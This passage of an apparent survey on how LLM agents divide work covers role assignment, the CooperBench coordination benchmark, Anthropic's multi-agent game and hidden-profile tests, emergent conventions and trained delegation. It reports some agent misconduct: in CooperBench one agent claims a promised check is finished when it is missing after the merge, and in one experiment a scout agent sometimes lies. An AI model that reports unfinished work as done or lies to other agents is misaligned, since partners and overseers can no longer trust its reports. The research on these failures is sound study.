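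Over a longer period, copies can begin to behave differently through memory or training. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), agents with equal skills settled into a stable division of labor over repeated rounds. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained a separate add-on for each of seven agents in a game where somebody has to clean up before anyone can harvest apples. Three became harvesters, three became cleaners, and one hardly moved. No agent had a role label, but they were no longer copies after the separate training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses rewards for the whole group to train a single model to place its own copies in complementary roles.

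### When a remedy becomes an assignment

A developer can give each agent a random seed, a start time or a number before anyone has seen the task, and none of these specifies which part of the work is the agent's own. The instruction "You write the search function" is clearly explicit assignment. In the cases in between, whether the assignment is explicit depends on who matches the labels to tasks.

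Suppose three agents working on the recipe program are numbered 1, 2 and 3. If they list the features in alphabetical order and each takes the feature whose position matches its number, agent 1 gets printing, agent 2 gets search and agent 3 gets the shopping list. The developer supplied the numbers and perhaps the rule, but didn't decide which agent would write which feature. This small protocol is close to what Yuan and colleagues gave their agents. If the developer also writes the numbered list of features, the agents only look up their jobs, so the developer has effectively assigned them.

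Whether a label assigns a role can depend on the task. A quantum computing engineer has no obvious part in a guessing game, but a "database specialist" on the recipe program will probably take charge of the storage format. Riedl's third prompt named two possible roles and left the agents to decide who would fill them. Carlini's compiler agents still chose their own tasks after he changed their tests, but a program now selected which failures each agent saw and so did part of the allocation.

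*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) had agents solve mathematics problems in roles such as planner and executor, then deleted the text describing the roles. The share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer rose from at most 12% to at least 85%. The new prompt also asked each agent for its best current answer, which must explain some of the change. The roles made the agents specialize but didn't produce a better first answer.

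A developer can give agents distinct labels and still let them choose their own parts. A one-bit label is enough to tell two agents apart, and ten bits are enough for a thousand. The agents also need a shared rule for using the labels to divide the work, or a way to agree on one.

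## Peers who agree on the split in conversation

Language model agents can talk over who does what, as people who share a job usually do. If the three agents on the recipe program could settle the features and the storage format in a few messages, nobody would need to design an auction, a numbering rule or claim files for them. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two agents whose parts overlap can coordinate through free conversation.

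### Two agents, two features

The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents must each add a different feature to the same program. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, which its partner can't see, and sees only the description of its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the receiver's next prompt. When both have finished or used up their 100 actions, a script merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

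The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for each set to make sure that the features could coexist. But the features overlap on purpose. In 77% of tasks, even the researchers' own separate solutions conflict. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues also gave both features to a single agent, and ran pairs that couldn't send messages. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

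| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents solved about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half as many as one agent solved alone. Letting the agents talk made no significant difference for any model.

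In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if each extra agent brought an extra feature. If features pass independently and at the same rate, the two-agent result implies that each passes about 83% of the time (√0.686 ≈ 0.83). Three features would then all pass 57% of the time, and four 47%. The actual results were well below this, so the extra agents probably also interfered with one another.

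Khatua and colleagues split and allocate the work before the agents start, so the agents only have to discuss the dependencies and the merge. They may redivide the two features as long as the merged code implements both, and occasionally they do this well. But an agent would have to ask what its partner's feature was before it could propose a different split.

Splitting the work doesn't have to produce results this poor. In the conference version of the study, Khatua and colleagues add that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

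### Where to edit and what to write

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps sending messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. Messaging reduced editing conflicts for most models. When a pair exchanged a plan in the first turn, its changes conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. Successful pairs also mentioned specific line numbers and files more often.

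Talking didn't raise the pairs' final success rate, partly because ordinary software could do the same job. When the benchmark used only a standard Git merge, messages raised GPT-5's success from 13.9% to 20.4%. When the benchmark then applied a cruder method that keeps both sides of any conflict, pairs reached about 27% whether or not they could talk.

The other reason is that the agents mostly agreed on where to edit, not on what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues call the first spatial coordination and the second semantic coordination. They illustrate them with a function in Jinja, a library for filling in templates, that groups items, for example users by city. One agent had to add an option, off by default, that treats "CA" and "ca" as different cities. Its partner had to add an option that reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same line of code, so the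 agents had to coordinate.

The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed on who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. To avoid a conflict, one agent put both options into its own version, but it reported that the city option was on by default. The other agent, which was responsible for that option, had mentioned the correct default earlier, but neither agent confirmed it or noticed the mismatch. According to Khatua and colleagues, one sentence stating the exact default would have prevented the failure.

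The prompt may explain part of this pattern. It included an instruction to share approaches early, but nearly all of its specific instructions concerned file paths and line ranges, so the agents roughly followed it. Khatua and colleagues report that revising the prompt helped only marginally. However, those revisions targeted vague messages about location, late coordination and missing status updates, so they did little to test whether agents would discuss content if told to.

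Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, tested how much a message about content helps. In their example, two agents change a shop's price service. One adds a cache, which keeps copies of prices for quick lookup, and makes the existing update function delete a copy when its price changes. The other adds a bulk update that writes new prices straight to the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict. But after a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the merged program still returns the cached price of 100.

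In the experiment, a script changed how 12 functions in the web framework Django worked, while a GPT-5.5 agent wrote code that used the old versions. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, though each part had worked alone. An accurate message describing the change prevented failure in 89 of the 108 runs. But a program generated those messages from a change that was already finished. Two agents working at the same time would each have to recognize which of its decisions affected the other and report them before the other built on a wrong assumption.

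The 97% failure rate comes from tasks designed to cause trouble. When Xia and colleagues gave agents pairs of real tasks from Django's history, only one of 834 runs showed this kind of failure. However, people had already reviewed and merged the changes those tasks came from, which may have removed the clashes, so the result doesn't show how common they are in unreviewed parallel work. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) makes a similar distinction between place and content, observing that current tools "often synchronize artifacts but not assumptions". It suggests that agents declare the assumptions behind each change so that software can check them for conflicts.

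### What went wrong in the conversations

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a root cause. In 42% of these runs, the cause was what the researchers call a failure of expectation, in which one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. For example, one agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where its code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as if that code wouldn't exist.

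Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes a blunter exchange. One agent began its message with "WAIT" and warned its partner that adding a certain piece of code to both branches would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that piece. The merged program contained the partner's version, which was wrong.

Another 32% of failures came from broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it finished, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner couldn't look at the code, so it couldn't verify the claim. The duty to inform partners, which is central to the theory of joint commitment, doesn't help much when an agent reports unfinished work as done.

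The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions. One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply, so both continued on their own assumptions.

These percentages rest on the researchers' judgment, and the categories overlap. An agent that ignores its partner's plan might have misunderstood it, forgotten it or paid it no attention. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that expectation failures arise because developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify. That wariness makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead the model, but an agent in a separate workspace can't verify anything its partner says about its code, so it must either trust the partner or ignore it.

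In the rare conversations that worked, agents made precise agreements and confirmed them. Some pairs settled who would handle which part, and both acknowledged the split. Others divided a file into blocks with exact boundaries. Sometimes an agent proposed two complete plans, each specifying what both agents would do, so its partner only had to pick one. Khatua and colleagues describe this coordination as unprompted, but their prompt told agents to divide files by line ranges, so that part wasn't entirely the agents' own idea.

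### Newer models and shared code

The same group repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in May 2026, this time letting peers exchange code through a shared Git repository. CooperBench (2026) reports that two peers solved 51% of the tasks and one agent solved 56%. The gap was about five percentage points, compared with about 20 for GPT-5.

Sharing code seems to have contributed a good deal to this. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, pairs that could only exchange messages solved 13 of 50 tasks, pairs with Git solved 28 and a single agent solved 24. Git also introduced a new problem, with both peers handing in identical code in about a third of the full set's tasks. CooperBench attributes this to the agents pulling in each other's work until they converged on one feature and lost the second.

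A third arrangement had a lead agent, a second member, a shared task list and a scratchpad where they could see each other's work. It solved 31 of the 50 tasks. It solved 15 without the scratchpad, 20 without the task list, and 35 without the fixed message types for making and answering requests. All these teams kept their lead, so the test doesn't directly measure how peers perform, but it suggests that agents gain more from seeing the state of the work than from rules about how to communicate.

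More surprisingly, none of the standard good habits was associated with fewer merge conflicts. Teams that declared early who owned what had conflicts in 81% of tasks, compared with 71% for teams that didn't. Teams that agreed on an interface (how their parts would connect) also had slightly more conflicts than other teams. These results don't show that the habits are harmful, since agents may discuss ownership more when they see a clash coming. The two features in this benchmark also nearly always require changes to the same files, so agents usually can't stay in separate files even if they agree to.

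By September 2026, peers in another system were doing about as well as one agent. *Relic* (2026) reports that two peers without a permanent lead solved 79.1% of 469 valid tasks, compared with 59.1% for the best previously released peers. In a check where every agent used Claude Opus 4.6, Relic's peers solved 28 of 47 tasks, ordinary peers solved 13, and one agent solved 26. A suitable structure can thus keep peers from doing much worse than one agent, but solving two more tasks out of 47 isn't evidence that the pair is better.

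Better models haven't removed the problem for agents that lack such a structure. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests from different developers. In one type of task, both requests changed the same code in ways that clashed when combined directly, though a careful solution could satisfy both. For example, one developer might want sorting to ignore capitalization and the other an option for descending order. In the other type, the agents had to agree on a shared interface.

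A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 62% of the clashing tasks and 86% of the interface tasks. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, solved 16% and 57%. Telling them that a peer existed didn't help significantly, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens. The agents often raised the right topics, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

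When Mediratta and colleagues had agents edit the code in turn, the agents solved around half of the tasks of each type. The CooperBench group also had more success with turn-taking on closely connected features. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), an agent finishes its feature and leaves a small test of whether it works. The next agent builds on that code and has to keep the test passing. On 14 tasks where later agents had tended to break earlier work, adding the test raised the number solved from 5 to 8, while designs with agents working at the same time solved 2 or 3. On two other sets of tasks, adding the test reduced the number solved by one each. The numbers are tiny, but the method lets an agent run a test of its partner's work instead of having to trust a promise.

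Outside software, talking seems to help a little. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how several agents plan in a physical environment, peers succeeded 39.6% of the time when they could communicate and 36.7% when they couldn't. With a central planner, the rate was 48.0%. Success fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

Khatua's group expects that training agents to cooperate will solve the problem, and Stanford HAI reports that the group doesn't think better prompting will be enough. There is still little evidence for this. CooperBench lists a fine-tuned "cooperator" model from April 2026 but gives no score for it. *CoRe-Code* (2026) trained a planner and a coder together using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and the pair produced better code than when either was left untrained. However, those agents had fixed roles, so they didn't need to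 negotiate a split.

### Up to 80 agents build a game

In August 2026, Anthropic tried a much larger task than having two agents build one small feature each. It gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to plan and build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository.

Anthropic compared five models and three prompts. The basic prompt told agents to form teams and work together. The second told them which types of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the CEO and told later agents to take assignments from it.

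The prompts made little difference, and every version produced bad games. The games ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic says that its models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. So the bad games don't show that the agents coordinated badly or that hierarchy is useless. A CEO that doesn't know what makes a game enjoyable can't give useful orders, however well the other agents follow them.

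The way the agents handled code is more informative. Anthropic counted how many of their pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to the main code, the groups actually merged. It also measured how much agents shared files. If an agent wrote a share w of a file, other agents wrote 1 − w. The agent's overall score is the average of 1 − w across its files, with each file weighted by w:

sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w.

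An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores 0.16/1.2, or about 0.13, while one that wrote 10% of each file it touched scores 0.9.

Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked in the same files but merged little. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few of them. They abandoned many of their changes after running into conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of work in shared files.

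Keeping to one's own files is a reasonable way to divide a project, and software teams often do it on purpose. It settles who edits which files but leaves open what goes in them, such as the recipe program's storage format. Sonnet 5's result shows that agents can edit shared files without blocking each other, but not that they agreed on how the game should work, because a pull request can merge cleanly and still break something. Anthropic also reports no game made by a single agent, so we can't tell whether any of these groups was better than one agent working alone.

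### Facts that only one agent knows

To agree on content, agents have to tell each other things that only one of them knows. The agent working on the shopping list might be the only one that noticed a proposed storage format can't hold amounts. If it doesn't mention this, or gives in when the others prefer that format, the group will choose badly even though one agent had the information it needed.

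Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists use to study human groups. Four agents discuss a decision, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then vote between two options. The facts they all know favor the wrong option, and the decisive facts are spread among individual members. For example, all four might know the same three points in favor of option A, while each also knows a different point in favor of option B. Each agent then sees A ahead by three to one, although their combined knowledge favors B by four to three.

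Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option by majority in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, though a single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time. If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would pick the right option 31% of the time. So the other models did little better than chance at best, and some did much worse, because the shared facts favored the wrong option.

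Human groups also tend to talk about what everyone knows, and members who hold a conflicting fact often don't mention it or don't press the point. Telling agents to trust a lone dissenter more would help here but could make them easier to mislead. In a separate Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5's success at pooling facts therefore doesn't seem to come from believing whatever other agents tell it.

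## Conventions and teamwork learned from experience

Agents that negotiate every split must exchange messages each time, and may still misunderstand each other. If they work together often, they could settle how to divide the work once and then rely on habit. Suppose two agents on the recipe program both need to change the file that defines the storage format. They could follow the rule that whoever opens the file first edits it, while the other works on something else. They can do this without roles or messages, as long as each can see who opened the file first and expects the other to follow the rule. Such a rule is a convention, a regularity that agents follow because they expect others to follow it.

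### Laws fixed in advance

A designer can write rules for agents before the work starts. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could control them all, and robots that negotiated whenever their paths crossed might have to negotiate at every step. A "social law", such as keeping to the right, would prevent most of these conflicts.

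They worked out two traffic laws for robots on a grid of paths. Under the first, every robot keeps moving along one fixed loop through all the points. Robots can't collide, even without sensors, but on a 10-by-10 grid a robot may have to travel 99 steps to reach the point just behind it. The second law is for robots that can detect others one step away. It adds a coarser grid of one-way streets, and at each junction the robot that arrived first goes first. If two arrive together, the one moving along a column has priority. Robots can then choose fairly direct routes without colliding.

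This junction rule adds a tie-breaker to the rule for editing a file. The claim files in Carlini's compiler project worked the same way. But somebody has to think of a good law, and Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding one automatically is NP-hard in general, as is scheduling tasks for a team of robots.

### Conventions that nobody designed

Designers also can't foresee every choice agents will face. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives the example of factory robots that must start using one of two attachment parts, both invented after the robots were built. Either part will do, but if two robots use different parts, joining their work has a high cost.

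Their solution is a learning rule in which each robot records its own payoffs and switches to the other part if that part has the higher total, so it doesn't need to know which part is more popular. Suppose a match has a payoff of 1 and a mismatch has a payoff of −1. A robot using part A meets one robot with A and two with B. Its total for A is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and its total for B, which it has never tried, is 0, so it switches to B.

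In a class of games that includes this one, a group that follows the rule is practically certain to settle permanently on one choice. When n agents meet at random, no rule based only on an agent's own experience can guarantee this in fewer than roughly n log n meetings, partly because some agents wait a long time for their first meeting. In simulations with 100 agents, remembering everything wasn't always best. Agents that erased their records whenever they switched choices reached 85% agreement within 800 meetings in 3,298 of 4,000 runs, compared with 3,010 for agents that kept their full records. Old payoffs can mislead an agent because they reflect what the others used to do.

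### When an agent breaks the rule

Social laws work only if agents obey them. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, following some laws may be irrational for them. For example, an agent with a deadline might gain by editing a shared file out of turn.

Research on normative multi-agent systems treats breaking a norm as a fault. An agent needs to work out which norm applies, detect violations, and recognize or impose sanctions. Agents working on the recipe program could see from the repository's history that the search agent had changed a file while another agent held it. The group might then undo the change and put the search agent last in line for that file.

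Older systems usually expressed norms in formal logic, and many gave agents the norms in advance. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) proposes using language models instead, since people discuss norms in ordinary language. An agent that was told off could infer which norm it had broken, store it in memory and pass it on to other agents. In the paper's example, a toddler asks a household robot for large scissors. The robot recognizes that handing them over would violate two norms, and offers to fetch safety scissors if the child's mother agrees.

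This is a proposal, not an experiment, so it doesn't show whether sanctions would change what language model agents do. An agent can only learn from a sanction it remembers. Carlini's agents started every session with an empty context, so they would have needed to find the rule, and perhaps the record of the breach, in the repository.

### The naming game

Language models can form conventions without a designer or sanctions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with a naming game. In each turn, two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 each pick one of ten letters. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five turns, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a group.

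Groups of each of the four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, came to use a single letter. All except the oldest Llama did so within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. In a simpler version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter after 99.4% of successes and switched after 97.3% of failures. This is close to the rule Shoham and Tennenholtz designed, although nobody gave it to the models.

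Groups came to favor some letters over others even when individual agents had no measurable preference. With the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with chance, but 56.3% of the time by the third. The increase came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent went back to M 84.8% of the time, but after the reverse sequence it went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Each success with M then made M more common, so the group developed a bias that testing agents without any history would have missed.

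Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a settled convention could be overturned by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. If conventions for dividing work are equally fragile, one faulty agent that always edits files out of turn could change how a large group works.

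A small trial may also be a poor guide to how a large group will behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured four models' response probabilities for each possible memory and used them to simulate groups of different sizes. Interaction could strengthen or reverse individual preferences, or create a group preference where individuals had none. For one pair of words, Llama agents individually preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second. Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

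### Agreement among a thousand agents

Agents in the naming game learn about the group one partner at a time, but those in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) saw everyone's current choice. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The researchers then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the others' choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory or reward and were not told to agree.

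Let m be the number of agents favoring the first option minus the number favoring the second, divided by the group's size. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

a formula that physicists use for magnets. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. In a group of 50 split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then joins the majority 60% of the time, and one with β = 3 does so 77% of the time. If β is at most 1, the group never develops a lasting majority. To reach full agreement in a reasonable time, a group of N agents needs β above about (ln N)/2, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

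For most models, β fell as groups grew, so only groups below a certain size could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026, but the models are from 2024, so current models may well have higher limits.

De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" for cooperation. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment didn't test whether agents can divide work or resist a mistaken majority. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* mentions a follow-up study in which groups of individually well-behaved agents agreed on bad decisions.

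### Using the same rule to act differently

Following the majority is a bad way to choose tasks, because it leaves the less popular ones undone. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to go slightly against small majorities, so its groups never reached consensus. But that tendency would help spread agents evenly over two tasks. Sinishaw and colleagues found the same tradeoff between matching and differing when copies of a model played games with each other.

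A convention can still divide labor if it tells agents to act differently in different circumstances. For the shared file, one possible rule is that the first to arrive edits. Another, odder but just as workable, is that the last to arrive edits. The outcome depends on whether the two agents follow the same rule:

| | Second agent follows "first edits" | Second agent follows "last edits" |
|---|---|---|
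| First agent follows "first edits" | only the first agent edits | both edit |
| First agent follows "last edits" | neither edits | only the second agent edits |

The agents take different actions exactly when they follow the same rule. Choosing between the rules is therefore like choosing a letter in the naming game, and agents might learn to agree on one through trial and error. However, the naming-game experiments don't show that language models would discover such a rule. Both agents would have to see the arrival order and notice that it matters. For ten tasks, they would need a cue that can put ten agents in order.

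Payoffs can also reward agents directly for being different. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute, and develop specialized roles over time. An agent that repeats what a richer rival already does well has little to gain, so a market can lead copies of an agent to specialize rather than converge as they do in a naming game.

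### Self-Organizing Agent Teams

Agents can learn more complicated habits if one of them studies how the team has worked and writes down what to change. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, built two teams of three different models this way. One team, with o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, learned from 15 mathematics competition problems, and the other from 25 graduate-level science questions.

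The team learns written strategies without changing the models' weights. A strategy divides a conversation into phases. For each phase, it specifies who takes part, how many rounds they talk, what they should do, and whether the other members later receive a summary. It can also include instructions for the whole team and a lasting role for each member.

1. The team starts with a simple strategy. Members solve a problem separately, discuss their answers for two rounds and vote.
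2. The member with the best training results reads the transcripts, looks for what went wrong, and proposes up to three revised strategies. It repeats this for six rounds on each training problem.
3. The full team tries every revision. If a revision solves the problem, the team tests it on five other training problems to see whether it works more widely. A separate copy of the model rejects strategies that contain answers or hints specific to a problem.
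4. A selection program picks up to ten strategies that complement one another and freezes them in a "strategy bank".
5. On a new problem, the team runs every strategy in the bank. Each run produces an answer with a short argument that a reader can check step by step.
6. One member acts as the judge. It looks for errors in the arguments, without solving the problem itself, and picks the best-supported answer.

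DeepSeek's unusual solutions sometimes caught cases that its two teammates missed, but also contained errors. One of the team's learned strategies addresses this by having all three members present their work, then having the other two recalculate the disputed steps without DeepSeek. Such habits depend on experience with particular teammates, which agents working together for the first time wouldn't have.

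The first team took tests in mathematics and physics, and the second in general knowledge and logic. Their average scores were:

| | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| One strong member playing every part, with similar compute | 58.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect selection among the members' individual answers | 59.0% | 79.6% |
| Self-organizing team | 66.7% | 72.8% |
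| Perfect selection among the team's candidate answers | 75.2% | 87.9% |

In mathematics and physics, the team outperformed its best member by 18 percentage points, but this overstates the value of teamwork because the team used much more compute. With compute roughly matched, the gap was 8 points. In knowledge and logic, it was less than one point.

The mathematics team also scored higher than perfect selection among its members' individual answers would have, so it solved problems that none of them had solved alone. On one competition problem, all three started with wrong answers. The o3-mini agent had the right idea but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the result. However, the team's judge could choose from up to ten candidate answers, while perfect selection was limited to the members' own, so extra attempts may explain some of the difference.

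The team's advantage seems to depend on using different models. Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies scored 56.0% in mathematics and physics, slightly below one o3-mini playing all the parts. Pappu and colleagues chose older models because stronger ones already score too high on several of the tests to leave room for improvement.

### Why recognizable answers help

Teams improved most over their best member on tests where a correct solution was easy to recognize. Pappu and colleagues showed ten outside models pairs of the teams' solutions, one right and one wrong, and measured how often they picked the right one. Across eight tests, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the team's improvement, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

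A likely reason is that a good idea helps a team only if the team accepts it. If one agent corrects a count, the others can repeat the calculation and confirm it. If an agent recalls an obscure fact, its teammates may have no way to check it, and the team can choose a confident mistake instead. The judge has the same difficulty. The knowledge team produced at least one correct answer for 87.9% of questions but chose correctly for only 72.8%. These results are a correlation over eight tests, and Pappu and colleagues didn't test whether making answers easier to check would improve the team.

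To learn from experience that a certain way of dividing a software project works, an agent must be able to tell whether the merged program runs correctly. Good tests would let it check this.

### Learned roles are still assigned

Self-Organizing Agent Teams still use explicit assignment. At least four of the ten strategies for science questions give a member a lasting role, such as "final auditor", and so does one of the ten mathematics strategies. Other strategies give named members duties for a single phase. One agent writes these roles during training, and the team receives them as instructions when it starts a new problem.

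Members can still work out how to divide a particular problem during the conversation. In one mathematics strategy, they first suggest methods that suit the problem. The first member then takes the first promising method that nobody has emphasized, the second takes a different one, and the third takes another method or a way of checking. The strategy sets the order in which members choose, but not which methods they choose. The rule for editing a file works similarly, except that it orders members by arrival time instead of by number.

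In *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), all the agents help revise their team. After each training task, they discuss how their work affected one another, then update their own instructions, their notes on each teammate's strengths and weaknesses, and the team's roles and rules. Distributing the review helps when the record is long. In a test on 220 failed runs by other teams, the best way to find the cause, for both shorter and longer records, was to analyze each agent's record separately and then exchange findings. Without the exchange, separate analyses did worse than one model reading the full record on shorter runs, but better on records of more than 128,000 tokens. On six sets of long tasks, teams that had revised themselves scored on average 6.6% higher than the hand-designed team they started from. These teams also began with assigned roles and learned to improve them.

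### Training models to delegate and cooperate

Written strategies are easy to read and edit, but agents have to receive them in every prompt. Training can instead build coordination into a model's weights. Reinforcement learning researchers tried this well before language models. In 2020, ROMA trained agents in the strategy game StarCraft II to infer their roles from what they observed, so that agents with similar roles behaved alike. People designed the training method to encourage roles, but they didn't have to define the roles themselves.

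In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that AI companies would do the same with language models. It expected hard-coded roles to be replaced by models that decide how many subagents to start and how to split a task, much as training had made the prompt "let's think step by step" unnecessary.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did part of this with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. It used reinforcement learning to train a lead agent to split a task among up to 100 subagents working in parallel. The subagents' weights stayed fixed, so only the lead learned. Because a lead can easily default to doing everything in sequence, Moonshot at first gave extra reward for parallel work and later phased out that reward. Pappu and colleagues describe a similar system, Conductor, which trains a controller to write instructions for the other agents and decide who communicates with whom.

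Both systems learn how to split the work instead of using a fixed split chosen by a person, but a coordinator still assigns the workers their parts. The systems therefore provide little evidence about whether training can teach peers to divide work. Training the subagents too could teach them to defer to whoever instructs them, a habit that seems to have contributed to a 2026 security incident.

### Working with unfamiliar partners

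In 2010, Peter Stone and colleagues posed the problem of "ad hoc teamwork", in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar partners without having agreed on anything beforehand. Agents that learn together often do badly at this because they develop habits that work only with their usual partners.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a game to illustrate how conventions learned with one partner can fail with another. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can turn on a light to help Bob guess which animal she saw. One pair might learn that the light means "cat" and another that it means "dog". Both pairs always succeed, but if they swap partners and keep their habits, they always fail. If half of a population uses each code, randomly paired strangers do no better on average than if Bob guessed at random.

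*ConventionPlay* (2026) treats a convention as a set of strategies. Agents score well together only when their conventions are compatible. A strategy that adapts to its partner can belong to several sets. Having every agent in a training population play with every other shows which conventions exist. An agent can then train with partners that use different conventions, instead of learning a single one with copies of itself.

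Learned coordination doesn't necessarily transfer to unfamiliar partners, even if it transfers to new tasks. Pappu and colleagues' strategies worked on new problems, but with the same three models in the same positions. When copies of o3-mini filled all three positions, most of the team's advantage disappeared, though this may be because the copies' ideas were less varied. Hao and colleagues' agents keep notes on particular teammates, which would be little use to a team with new members.

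Unlike Alice and Bob, language model agents can explain a convention in words. A newcomer to the recipe program could read in the repository that the first agent to open a file edits it. But the newcomer might not follow the rule, since agents in CooperBench often failed to keep agreements they had just made.

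## Assigned roles compared with self-chosen roles

An agent that joins late can take on a written role without having learned the habits that the other agents developed together. If the instructions for the recipe program put one agent in charge of the storage format, the others can send questions about it to that agent, even if a different copy of the model fills the role each day. Assigned roles are one kind of organizational scaffold, meaning structure imposed from outside. Other kinds include a hierarchy, a set order of work and review steps. Researchers disagree about how much of this structure language model agents need.

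### What a scaffold can specify

MOISE+, a 2002 model by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, details what an organization of agents can contain. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* divides the description into three parts and illustrates them with a soccer team.

The structure lists the roles, each of which is a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it joins a group. Links between roles determine whom an agent may know about, talk to or give orders to. Authority includes the right to talk, so a coach who commands the players may also speak to them. Attackers are a kind of player, so the coach commands them too. The structure also specifies how many agents each role needs and which roles one agent may combine. For example, the team has exactly one leader, who may also play as a back.

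The functional part is a tree of goals. To score, the team must move the ball to midfield, then into attack, and then shoot. Each goal can split into smaller ones that agents achieve in order, in parallel or as alternatives. The designer bundles goals into missions, and an agent that takes on a mission commits to every goal in it. It must also wait its turn, so a midfielder goes for the ball only once the ball has reached midfield.

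The third part connects roles to missions through duties and permissions. For instance,

obl(middle, m2, Any)

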